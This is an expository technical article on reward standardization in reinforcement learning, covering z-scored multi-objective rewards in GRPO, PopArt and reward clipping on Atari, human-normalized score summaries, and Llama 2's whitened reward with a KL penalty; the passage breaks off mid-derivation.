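# Reward standardization in multi-objective reinforcement learning and reward-model ensembles

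## What standardizing a reward does

Reward standardization in reinforcement learning rescales a set of reward scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The new scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever their original units. Practitioners also call this step whitening, and a rescaled score a z-score. They use it to keep training stable and to add up rewards in different units, such as a 0-or-1 mark for a correct answer and a quality rating out of ten. When rewards are added together, standardization also determines how much quality the trained system will give up for a correct answer.

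### Policies, rewards and advantages

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and feedback. The system follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions, which is now usually a neural network. Its actions receive numerical rewards, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions with high rewards more likely. For an agent that plays Atari games, the actions are joystick moves and the reward is points. For a language model, the policy is the model, the action is a whole response to a prompt, and the reward is a score for that response.

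A program can score some outputs by comparing a mathematics answer with the known solution or running code against its tests. Programs can't check whether a summary reads well, so for such tasks developers train a reward model, a network that predicts human judgment. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed people four continuations of a text, asked them to pick the best, and trained a network whose scores predict their choice. These comparisons determine only the differences between scores on the same prompt, so the zero point is arbitrary. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, in which developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally optimize the language model against the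 reward model.

Training algorithms for language models usually use an advantage rather than the raw reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the advantage as how much better or worse a response is than the average response to its prompt. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the change is larger when the advantage is further from zero. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, computes advantages by standardizing rewards within a group of responses to one prompt.

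A developer with several rewards needs to combine them into one number per response. The usual choice is a weighted sum, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where wᵢ is the weight on reward rᵢ.

### The exchange rate

In a raw weighted sum, one more unit of reward i adds wᵢ to the total and one more unit of reward j adds wⱼ, so one unit of i is worth wᵢ/wⱼ units of j. The developer sets this exchange rate by choosing the weights.

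If the developer standardizes first, each reward enters the sum as

z = (r − μ)/s,

where μ is the mean and s the standard deviation. One more unit of reward i now raises its z-score by 1/sᵢ and the total by wᵢ/sᵢ, so one unit of i is worth

(wᵢ/sᵢ) / (wⱼ/sⱼ)

units of j. The means have dropped out and the standard deviations have not. With equal weights the exchange rate is simply sⱼ/sᵢ, which makes a unit of reward expensive to lose where scores vary little and cheap where they vary a lot.

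Four responses to one prompt might have correctness scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and quality scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, with each reward weighted 1. Correctness has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Quality has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of √5, about 2.24.

| Response | Correctness | Quality | Raw sum | Sum of z-scores, statistics from these four | Sum of z-scores, correctness statistics from a sample with a 99% pass rate |
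|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.55 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 | −0.55 | −9.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0.34 | −8.61 |

Response 4, a wrong answer of high quality, has the highest raw sum, but response 2, a correct answer of middling quality, has the highest sum of z-scores. Standardization changes how much a correct answer counts for, from one quality point to 2.24/0.5, or about 4.5. This outweighs response 4's four-point lead in quality over response 2, so response 2 now scores higher. Response 1 is also correct, but it trails response 4 by six quality points and still scores lower.

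There is no more reason to treat the raw sum as the true objective than the standardized sum. The raw sum's trade-off between quality and correctness depends on someone's decision to score quality up to 8 and correctness up to 1, and a quality rating out of 100 would have swamped correctness. Standardizing each reward removes this dependence on scale. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that multiplying any one reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, leaves the ranking of responses by summed z-scores unchanged. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) recommends normalization on similar grounds, to separate a quantity's natural magnitude from its relative importance. That seems right, but somebody still has to choose the relative importance of each reward, and if a developer leaves all the weights at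 1, the spread of the scores determines it.

The order of operations also matters. A developer can add the raw rewards and then standardize the total (sum-then-standardize) or standardize each reward and then add (standardize-then-sum). In the example, standardizing the raw totals of 3, 5, 6 and 8 gives about −1.39, −0.28, 0.28 and 1.39. Response 4 still comes first, but both correct responses now have negative advantages, so training would make them rarer. *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that dividing the total by its own standard deviation changes the size of the update but not the relative weights of the rewards within it. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, standardizes each reward before adding because a high-variance reward can otherwise dominate the advantage, even when the developer gave the other rewards substantial weight.

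### Pass rates and the price of a failure

The last column of the table uses the same four responses, scores and weights. It changes only the reference distribution for correctness, which is the set of samples used to compute the mean and standard deviation.

A 0-or-1 reward makes the effect easy to calculate. If a fraction p of the reference samples pass, the mean is p and the variance is p(1 − p). Standardizing then gives a success the score √((1 − p)/p) and a failure the score −√(p/(1 − p)), the expressions that Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives for GRPO. The distance between them is

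1/√(p(1 − p)).

After standardization, a correct answer scores 2 standard deviations higher than an incorrect one when the pass rate is 50%, 3.3 higher at 90%, and about 10 higher at 99%. The gap is symmetric around 50%, so it is also about 10 at a 1% pass rate. At 99%, a success scores only 0.1 and a failure scores −9.95, so each rare failure is penalized far more strongly than each success is rewarded. At 1%, each rare success gets the large score, and it is positive.

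With the quality statistics held fixed, a correct answer is worth 4.5 quality points at a 50% pass rate and 22.5 at 99%. Responses 1 and 4 therefore swap places between the two columns. They tie at a pass rate of exactly five in six, where a correct answer is worth six quality points, the gap between their quality scores.

Small groups cannot reach the extreme values. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves that the same expressions hold in a finite group, with p as the share of correct responses in it. In a group of eight with a single failure p is 7/8, and success and failure lie about 3 standard deviations apart. With no failures at all the standard deviation is zero and correctness contributes nothing. A gap of 10 needs a reference set of about a hundred responses, or a larger one. (Some implementations divide by one less than the number of samples when they compute the variance. For a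 group of eight that shrinks every z-score by about 6%, and it leaves the exchange rate alone as long as both rewards get the same treatment.)

### Which samples supply the mean and standard deviation

GRPO computes the mean and standard deviation from the group of responses to one prompt. Each group has its own spread, so the exchange rate between rewards differs from prompt to prompt. A correct answer offsets a larger loss of quality on a prompt the model nearly always solves than on one it solves half the time.

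Other methods compute the statistics over the whole batch, meaning all the responses to all the prompts in one training step. Every prompt in the batch then shares one exchange rate between rewards, but the statistics mix differences between responses with differences between prompts. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025), which trains a model to rewrite search queries and documents, tried a batch-wide method and found that the advantage depended mostly on the difficulty of the query and less on how well the model had rewritten the text.

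A running average includes data from further back. Van Hasselt and colleagues keep running estimates of the mean and scale of the values their agents learn to predict. They move each estimate a small fraction of the way toward every new value, so recent experience counts most.

The remaining option is to compute the statistics on a fixed sample, usually drawn from the policy before reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the starting language model. In runs where they kept collecting human labels, they retrained the reward model 19 more times, and the fixed reference kept all the versions on the same scale. *ORPG* (2026) also computes its statistics for helpfulness and safety scores on a held-out calibration set.

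Groups, batches and running averages all draw on responses from the policy in training, so the objective changes even when the reward weights stay fixed. As the policy's pass rate rises above 50%, the standard deviation of correctness shrinks, and the number of quality points needed to offset an error climbs from 4.5 to 7.5 at a 90% pass rate and 22.5 at 99%. If a policy starts at 1%, this number falls until the policy solves half its prompts, then rises. The spread of quality will usually change during training too, so the actual path is hard to predict.

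In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) standardize rewards with fixed statistics. They train a medical question-answering model at Alibaba on a mixture of 0-or-1 rule checks and reward-model scores. Before training, they sample responses from the initial policy, compute a mean and standard deviation for each reward, and use those numbers throughout training. They argue that statistics recomputed during training fluctuate drastically early on, when the policy is changing fast, making the objective unstable.

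Freezing the scale stops the drift but gives no reason to think that the frozen exchange rate is a good one. If the starting policy passes a check 99% of the time, failing that check would carry the same large penalty for the whole run. Xu and colleagues also clip z-scores at a threshold, 5 in their example, which would change that failure's score from −9.95 to −5. At this threshold, clipping affects failures only on checks with a pass rate above about 96%. They also vary the weights during training according to task difficulty, risk and redundancy between rewards, so their exchange rates still change, but by a rule that the developers wrote.

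### When rescaling is harmless

When the objective contains only a single reward, multiplying that reward by a positive constant never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the environment, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes. It does change the size of the updates, much as changing the learning rate would. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) works out one such case, in which a method standardizes one reward within groups and then again across the batch. If the reward varies within only M of the batch's B groups, the second step multiplies every advantage by √(B/M). For example, if it varies within a quarter of the groups, every update doubles.

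The guarantee applies when all rewards are divided by the same constant. Standardization within groups divides each group by a different number, which can do harm even with one reward. Rewards for very easy and very hard prompts have small standard deviations, so dividing by them can produce unstable gradients. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, calls this problem difficulty bias. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) finds that when models are trained to predict the probability of chance outcomes, dividing by the group's standard deviation overestimates the advantage of overconfident predictions, and the trained models become overconfident. Without the division, the advantage estimates are approximately unbiased.

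Several rewards break the guarantee for the reason already given: rescaling one of them changes the exchange rate.

Rescaling a reward can also change the best policy when the objective includes a penalty, since the penalty is one more quantity in the sum. Language-model training commonly includes a KL penalty, which is a coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the policy from its starting model. Doubling the reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues subtract such a penalty from their standardized reward, so their β is in effect the number of standard deviations subtracted per unit of divergence, where the standard deviation is that of the reward model's scores under the starting policy.

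In Mroueh's analysis of a 0-or-1 reward, the best compromise between reward and penalty multiplies the starting model's odds of success by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between the scores for success and failure. Suppose that β is 1 and the starting model succeeds half the time. With the raw reward, the gap is 1, so the odds rise from 1 to 2.7 and the pass rate settles at 73% however long training continues. With the standardized reward, the gap starts at 2 and the pass rate reaches 88% in the first round. The gap is then 3.1, so the next round reaches 96%, and the one after that passes 99%. β stays the same, but the penalty becomes weaker relative to the reward as the gap grows. These figures for repeated rounds assume that each round finds its exact optimum, which real training does not. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt has no such effect, because it leaves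 the gap unchanged.

Adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best when the agent controls how long an episode lasts. For example, an agent might choose between stopping at once for a reward of 5 and working for three steps at 2 points each, for a total of 6. Working is better, but if a developer centres the rewards by subtracting a mean of 1 from each, stopping yields 4 and working yields 3. In a task that never ends, with future rewards discounted by a factor γ per step, a shift of c adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the difference to terminal states, because a constant shift satisfies the conditions that preserve the optimal policy only if episodes do not end. This problem mostly does not arise with language models,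 because when a response gets one score at its end, the shift is applied once, whatever the response's length.

### Signal and noise in a standard deviation

Scores differ for two reasons. Some responses really are better than others, and the instrument that scores them makes errors. If the errors are independent of the true quality, the variances add:

s² = variance of true differences + variance of measurement error.

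*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model's score on one prompt as true usefulness times a scale, plus an offset and random noise. It uses the ratio of scale to noise to measure how accurate the model can be. Standardization does not account for this ratio, so two rewards with the same s get the same influence even if one is nearly all signal and the other nearly all noise.

Dividing by s sometimes helps, as it did in a test by Ichihara and colleagues. The test had 50 actions, each with a true value drawn from a distribution with standard deviation 1, and three rewards that reported the true value with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. (The middle reward also subtracted a tenth of the noisiest one.) Across the 50 actions, the true value accounts for about 1% of the variance in the noisiest reward and 99% in the cleanest. Dividing by s shrinks the noisiest reward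 about tenfold and barely changes the cleanest, and the policy trained on separately standardized rewards improved faster than the one trained on the raw sum. The design favours standardization, because all three rewards contain the same true differences and a large s can only mean more noise. If the large s had come from real differences between actions, dividing by it would have shrunk those differences.

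Dividing by the standard deviation does the most damage when the responses in a group hardly differ. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* reports that in the search-query experiments, standardization within groups amplified negligible sampling noise in the rewards from around 0.00001 to 1. *CONCUR* (2026) works through a group of eight in which seven responses have the same score and one scores lower by δ. The standard deviation is δ/√8 and the lower score is 7δ/8 below the mean, so δ cancels and the z-score is −2.47 however small δ is. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes a similar problem with scoring errors. When a reward model mistakenly gives one confusing response an extreme score, the outlier inflates the group's mean and standard deviation but still receives a disproportionately large advantage.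 Li and colleagues dropped the division from their training because it amplified the noise in finely graded rewards.

Noise also changes the pass-rate formula. Suppose an automatic checker rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, and the policy is right 99% of the time. The formulas in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) then give a pass rate of 89% and a standard deviation of 0.31 for the checker's scores. A correct answer scores on average 2.6 standard deviations above a wrong one, compared with 10 under a perfect checker. Most of the spread comes from the checker's mistakes, and the standard deviation would still be 0.3 if the policy made no errors.

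## Atari: reward clipping, adaptive rescaling and human-normalized scores

Researchers test reinforcement learning agents on the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of more than 60 Atari 2600 games. The size of the scores varies widely between games. A rally in Pong adds or subtracts 1 point, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. An algorithm that learns all the games with the same settings needs a way to handle this range. Researchers have tried clipping the rewards and rescaling the learning targets, and the two methods produce agents that play differently.

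### Why large scores upset training

*Human-level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2015) presented the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learns to play Atari games from the screen image. For each joystick action, its network predicts a value, which is the sum of future rewards, discounted so that later rewards count for less. The agent mostly plays the action with the highest predicted value. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring each prediction closer to a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next screen.

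The size of each adjustment is proportional to the error and to a step size the developer fixes in advance. Errors grow with the scores, so a step size that suits Pong is far too large for a game with rewards in the thousands. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that the problem is worse in the lower layers of the network. The adjustment there multiplies the error by the last layer's weights, and both grow in proportion to the targets, so doubling every score quadruples the adjustment. When they trained Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, on 57 games without any rescaling, the typical gradient varied by more than six orders of magnitude from game to game, which is too wide a range for any single step size to work.

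### What clipping does to the objective

Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network on each of 49 games, using the same architecture, learning algorithm and settings throughout. Because the scale of scores varies greatly from game to game, they clipped positive rewards at 1 and negative rewards at −1 during training, and left zeros unchanged. They tested the agents on the unmodified games.

Clipping has no effect on Pong, where every reward already lies between −1 and 1. But it changes the rewards in Ms. Pac-Man, where a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost is worth 100 to 1,600, according to van Hasselt and colleagues.

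| Event | Game points | Clipped reward | Points divided by 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a pellet | 25 | 1 | 0.016 |
| Eating the cheapest ghost | 100 | 1 | 0.063 |
| Eating the dearest ghost | 1,600 | 1 | 1 |

In the game, the most valuable ghost is worth 1,600 points, or 64 pellets. Dividing all rewards by 1,600 preserves that ratio, but clipping makes the ghost worth the same as one pellet. An agent choosing between that ghost and two pellets would favour the pellets under the clipped objective and score 1,550 fewer points. When all of a game's rewards are at least 1, an agent trained with clipping maximizes how often it scores rather than how much. Van Hasselt and colleagues call this a good heuristic for Atari but point out that it relies on knowledge about Atari that may not hold in other domains.

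Dividing by a constant avoids the distortion, but the developer has to choose the constant before training, without knowing how large the values in a new game will be. The values also grow as the agent improves, so a divisor that suits early scores may be much too small a few million frames later.

### How PopArt rescales the targets

Van Hasselt and colleagues propose an alternative, PopArt ("Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets"). It standardizes the value targets with running statistics and leaves the rewards unchanged.

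The network's last layer multiplies the features h from the layers below by weights w and adds a constant b, giving a normalized output n = w·h + b. The prediction in game points is σn + μ, where μ and σ are the current estimates of the targets' mean and standard deviation.

1. Compute the new target Y in game points.
2. Update the statistics: μ′ = (1 − β)μ + βY for the mean, ν′ = (1 − β)ν + βY² for the average square, and σ′ = √(ν′ − μ′²). The constant β sets how quickly old targets lose influence.
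3. Correct the last layer to match the new statistics: w′ = (σ/σ′)w and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′.
4. Compare the corrected output with the normalized target (Y − μ′)/σ′ and take an ordinary gradient step on the error.

The correction in step 3 keeps the agent's predictions the same when μ and σ change. Suppose μ is 10, σ is 5, and on some screen w·h is 0.3 and b is 0.1. The normalized output is 0.4, so the prediction is 12 points. A run of high scores then moves μ to 20 and σ to 10. Without the correction, the same output would now mean a prediction of 24 points, although the agent has learned nothing new about this screen. The correction halves w·h to 0.15 and changes b to −0.95. The output becomes −0.8, and the prediction is still 10 × (−0.8) + 20 = 12 points.

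Updating the statistics before taking the gradient step protects the network from unusually large targets, because a new target's normalized value cannot exceed √((1 − β)/β), which is about 100 when β is 0.0001. This bound equals the z-score of a success at a pass rate of β, because the new target has weight β in the statistics used to standardize it, just as successes do at that pass rate.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested the parts of the method on a small regression problem. A network had to output the value of binary numbers between 0 and 1,023, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Plain gradient descent needed a small step size to remain stable on the rare large targets, and it barely improved between them. Rescaling without the last-layer correction allowed a step size ten times larger, but errors on the smaller numbers jumped after each large one because the new statistics had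 changed all the outputs. With the correction, the network could use the larger step size and update its statistics much faster, and it performed much better than with either of the other methods.

Within one game, PopArt does not change the objective. The same μ and σ apply to every action, so the action with the highest normalized value also has the highest value in points. PopArt also avoids the problem that centred rewards cause when episodes vary in length, because it subtracts the mean from the target and adds it back to the prediction. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that, for ordinary gradient descent, PopArt is equivalent to leaving the targets in game points and dividing the updates to the lower layers by σ², so it acts as an automatic adjustment of the step size.

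### Atari agents with and without clipping

For the main experiment, van Hasselt and colleagues ran Double DQN on 57 games in its original form, with clipped rewards and clipped errors, and again with PopArt in place of the clipping. They also ran a version with neither to show how widely the gradients vary. After training for 200 million frames, they took the best agent for each game and averaged its score over 100 episodes of up to 30 minutes. With PopArt, typical gradients on 95% of the games stayed roughly between 1 and 20. With clipping, they spanned almost four orders of magnitude, because clipping limits the size of each reward but not how often rewards arrive.

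The scores moved a long way in both directions, as these six games show.

| Game | Random play | Human | Double DQN, clipped | Double DQN with PopArt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 258 | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |
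| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent treats ghosts and pellets alike. The PopArt agent actively hunts ghosts and scores nearly twice as much.

In Time Pilot, however, the clipped agent scored higher than the PopArt agent. The PopArt agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and opens the next level, while the clipped agent learned the safer strategy of ignoring the mothership and shooting at anything that moves. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame the discount factor of 0.99, which makes both agents optimize only the rewards of the next dozen or so seconds. With such a short horizon, maximizing points led to a lower final score than maximizing the number of hits.

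Some of the differences have causes other than the change in objective. The PopArt agent scored below random play in Star Gunner (589 points), Chopper Command and Wizard of Wor, so it probably failed to learn those games, whatever its objective. The experiment changed both the objective and the size of the updates, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Also running PopArt on clipped rewards, as a later paper did, would help separate the two effects.

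### One network for 57 games

Training a separate network for each game limits the harm from badly scaled rewards. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) instead trained a single network on all 57 games at once. At test time, the network received only the screen and had to infer the game from it.

They started from IMPALA, in which many copies of the agent play in parallel and one learner updates the shared network. The network outputs both a policy and an estimate of the current screen's value. Each policy update is proportional to the return (the discounted sum of the rewards that followed) minus that estimate. Games with large returns therefore change the shared weights more, and the agent learns the other games less well.

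Clipping only partly evens out the size of updates across games. Hessel and colleagues list three things that determine the size of a game's updates: the scale of its rewards, how often the agent receives them, and how well the agent already plays. Even with clipping, a game that gives 1 point every second has far larger returns than one that gives 1 point a minute, and a game's returns grow as the agent improves.

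To fix this, they keep a separate mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ for each game i, and a separate value output with its own last-layer correction. The policy update for game i then uses the return and the value estimate in units of σᵢ. The training code needs the game's index to select the right statistics, but the policy never does. With unclipped rewards, the running mean for Crazy Climber rose above 2,500, while Bowling's never passed 15.

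Hessel and colleagues trained IMPALA with and without PopArt, on both clipped and unclipped rewards. Each agent saw about 11.4 billion frames, as many as 57 separate DQN agents would. The table gives the median score over the 57 games, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. Test episodes began either after a random period of idling or from positions that human players had reached.

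| Training rewards | Start of test episodes | IMPALA | IMPALA with PopArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped | Random | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Clipped | Human | 28.5% | 101.5% |
| Unclipped | Random | 0.3% | 107.0% |
| Unclipped | Human | 1.0% | 93.7% |

(The paper's text gives about 101% for the unclipped PopArt agent, where its table has 107.0%.)

Without clipping or PopArt, the network learned nothing on at least half the games. PopArt nearly doubled the median human-normalized score even when rewards were clipped, which fits the argument that reward frequency and the agent's skill matter as well as reward scale. A control agent with the extra value outputs but no rescaling did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, so those outputs did not cause the gain. With PopArt, clipping made little difference to the median, though a median can hide large changes on individual games, such as those in Ms. Pac-Man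 and Time Pilot.

The method also helped on DmLab-30, a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks such as navigation and laser tag. The average score, with each task's score capped at human level, rose from 60.6% to 73.5%.

Dividing each game's updates by σᵢ affects the policy in the same way as weighting game i by 1/σᵢ in a sum over games, so the exchange rate from the previous section applies between games too. Hessel and colleagues make this choice so that all tasks have a similar impact on learning. The weights also change during training. In Crazy Climber and Q\*bert, the statistics grew by several orders of magnitude as the agent improved, which reduced the influence of each game point correspondingly.

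A game with almost no rewards causes the opposite problem, because the standard deviation of its returns, σ, approaches zero. Hessel and colleagues do not let σ fall below 0.0001. Their implementation takes the gradient step before updating the statistics, so the bound of √((1 − β)/β) does not protect the network here. A first return of 1 after a long stretch of zeros could enter the update as 10,000. They also limit the overall size of the gradient, which would prevent most of the damage, and they report that updating the statistics first wasn't necessary.

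### Competing for capacity and competing for an action

The weights between games matter less than the same weights would within a single task, because games such as Pong and Gopher never require different moves on the same screen. A large enough network could in principle play each game as well as a specialist does, and then no choice of positive weights would change the best policy. But the games share the network's capacity and training updates, so rescaling determines which games a limited network learns first and which it learns poorly.

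When several rewards score the same language model response, the best response by one reward may not be the best by another. The policy then has to trade one reward against the other, and a larger network does not remove this conflict. Pac-Man faces a similar choice between ghosts and pellets because it can only turn one way at a junction, which is why clipping the rewards changed how the agent played.

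PopArt's results on 57 games are good evidence that updates of similar size help one network learn many tasks. They provide little evidence on whether standardization sensibly balances two rewards for the same action, because no action in the experiment received competing rewards from different games.

### Scores relative to a random player and a human

The percentages in the IMPALA results are human-normalized scores:

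(agent − random)/(human − random).

Here agent, random and human are the average scores of the trained agent, a policy that presses buttons at random, and a human tester. Random play gets a normalized score of 0 and the human gets 1, or 100%. The formula has the same form as a z-score, with the random policy's score in place of the mean and the gap between the human and random scores in place of the standard deviation.

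Researchers use human-normalized scores mainly to report results, but the scores can also affect training. Hessel and colleagues tuned settings such as the learning rate by training 24 agents in parallel and favouring the ones that did best. They judged the agents by their average human-normalized score, with each game capped at 100%, so progress beyond human level on one game could not compensate for failure on another.

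Uncapped averages of human-normalized scores depend heavily on games where the human did badly. In Video Pinball, the human tester scored only 1,411 points more than random play, compared with 69,546 more in Private Eye. An extra 1,411 points therefore adds 100 percentage points to an agent's normalized score in Video Pinball and about 2 in Private Eye.

The clipped Double DQN agent beat random play in Video Pinball by about 294,000 points, 208 times the human player's margin over random play (20,800%). This game supplies 57% of the agent's total over all 57 games. The raw scores in van Hasselt and colleagues' appendix give the following summaries for the agent. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores.

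| Summary of Double DQN's scores | All 57 games | Without Video Pinball |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 641% | 281% |
| Interquartile mean | 136% | 125% |
| Median | 118% | 115% |

By the mean, the agent is more than six times as good as a human. By the median, it is slightly better than one.

Whether PopArt improved the mean score also depends on the same game, Video Pinball. Van Hasselt and colleagues report that PopArt did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games, with a median difference of +0.4% and a mean difference of +34%. The raw scores reproduce the +34% only if random play in Video Pinball earns 0 points, but the table lists 16,257. With the listed figure, the gap between the human and random scores shrinks from 17,668 points to 1,411, PopArt's loss to clipping on that game becomes about 180 times that gap, and the mean difference falls below −250%. Leaving the game out gives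 about +60%. Either the table or the calculation probably contains an error. The median difference hardly depends on this one reference score, but the mean difference changes sign with it and is therefore a poor basis for choosing between methods.

### The median, the interquartile mean and world records

The median also has defects. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out that an agent could score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median. They also found that the median is noisy. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows only two to three hours of play per game, and then drew small samples from these runs to see how much a published result might vary by chance. Estimating the median with reasonable precision took 50 to 100 runs, while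 most earlier papers on the benchmark had used 3 or 5.

They recommend the interquartile mean instead, which pools the runs from all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. A few extreme games cannot dominate it, and a collapse on nearly half the games would lower it sharply. Detecting a given improvement also takes far fewer runs with the interquartile mean than with the median. On the full benchmark, two agents, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, had normalized scores above 50 in James Bond, where the human tester beat random play by just 274 points. With 55 games, a score of 50 on one of them adds 91 percentage points to the mean, but the interquartile mean discards that score.

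Agarwal and colleagues found that the algorithms ranked differently by median than by interquartile mean, so the choice of summary can change which one ranks higher. They also suggest reporting the probability that one algorithm beats another on a randomly chosen game. This measure ignores the size of a win, but it does not depend on the reference scores, because rescaling a game's scores does not change which algorithm scored higher.

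Papers using Procgen, a set of 16 game-like tasks, had normalized scores by those of PPO, a standard training algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues show that this, like normalizing by human testers' scores, lets a small fraction of the tasks determine the mean. They recommend normalizing by each task's estimated minimum and maximum scores instead.

Trimming outliers limits the influence of a weak baseline, but the baseline still affects which runs fall in the middle half and how much they count. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) replaced the human tester with the human world record, which exists for 58 of the 61 games they considered. Normalized by the tester's scores, the records have a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%. Rainbow, a leading agent at the time, had a median of about 200% and a mean of about 800%,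 which readers could take as superhuman. Measured against the records, the same published scores have a median of 4.2%, and Rainbow beats the record in 2 games.

Scores also depend on the time allowed for each episode. In easy games the agent never dies, so its score grows roughly in proportion to the time limit, and a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a 5-minute one. Toromanoff and colleagues note that several strong agents have almost the same score in Video Pinball because they all reach the limit. The human records took several hours of play. When the researchers retrained Rainbow under stricter rules with no time limit, its median score normalized by the human records was 2.8%, and it beat the record in 3 games. They too prefer the median to the mean, and when they compute the mean, they cap scores at twice the record in games where scores are unlimited.

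### What papers report in 2025 and 2026

The interquartile mean has become common, though it has not replaced the other summaries. *EVaDE* (2025), on agents that learn a model of the game, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which tests agents on modified games, both report the interquartile mean of human-normalized scores. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) does too, on the grounds that Breakout, Boxing and Krull are relatively easy for agents and would inflate the mean. The human reference scores in those games are also low; in Krull, the human tester scored only about two-thirds more than random play.

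*Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) reports that its new method has a mean human-normalized score of 31.33, a median of 4.09 and an interquartile mean of 4.98, where 1 is human level. The method leads the other agents on all three measures, but the order among those agents depends on the measure. IMPALA-Macro, a variant of IMPALA, has a higher mean than plain IMPALA (18.01 versus 16.55) but a lower interquartile mean (2.69 versus 3.17).

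*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still normalizes with random and human scores that it credits to Mnih and colleagues, and these match the table van Hasselt and colleagues published in 2016. In Boxing, random play scores 0.1 points and a professional human tester scores 12.1, so each additional point raises an agent's normalized score by more than 8 percentage points.

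## Llama 2: a whitened reward weighed against a KL penalty

Meta trained Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models released in 2023, with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Both can score the same response, so their scores can conflict, unlike the rewards from two separate Atari games. Meta used a rule to pick one score for each response rather than adding the two, then whitened the picked scores before subtracting a KL penalty. Whitening therefore doesn't balance the two rewards against each other, but it still determines how strong the penalty is relative to the reward.

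### From two scores to one reward

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two sometimes trade off, which makes it hard for one model to do well on both, according to *Llama 2* (2023). A sigmoid function maps each model's raw score to a number between 0 and 1. For reinforcement learning, Meta turned these scores into a reward in four steps.

1. Select one score. Use the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe responses, or if the safety score is below 0.15. Otherwise use the helpfulness score.
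2. Invert the sigmoid with the logit function, ln(R/(1 − R)), which recovers the raw score.
3. Whiten the result.
4. Subtract the KL penalty, with coefficient β.

The second step restores differences that the sigmoid compresses. Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 are only 0.009 apart, but their logits are 2.3 apart.

Meta whitened the reward to increase stability and to balance it properly with the KL penalty. It set β to 0.01 for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and to 0.005 for those with 34 and 70 billion. In its description of the reward, Meta does not specify which samples it used to compute the mean and standard deviation.

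Meta needed whitening only for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm it added late in the project. Earlier versions used rejection sampling, in which the developer samples several responses to a prompt and fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring one. Rejection sampling didn't require whitening because whitening can't change which response scores highest.

### Why the scale of a single reward matters

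For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting policy produces response y, and π(y) the probability under the trained policy. Training maximizes the average, over responses drawn from π, of

r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

Now define a third policy,

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

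β ln Z − β KL(π, π\*).

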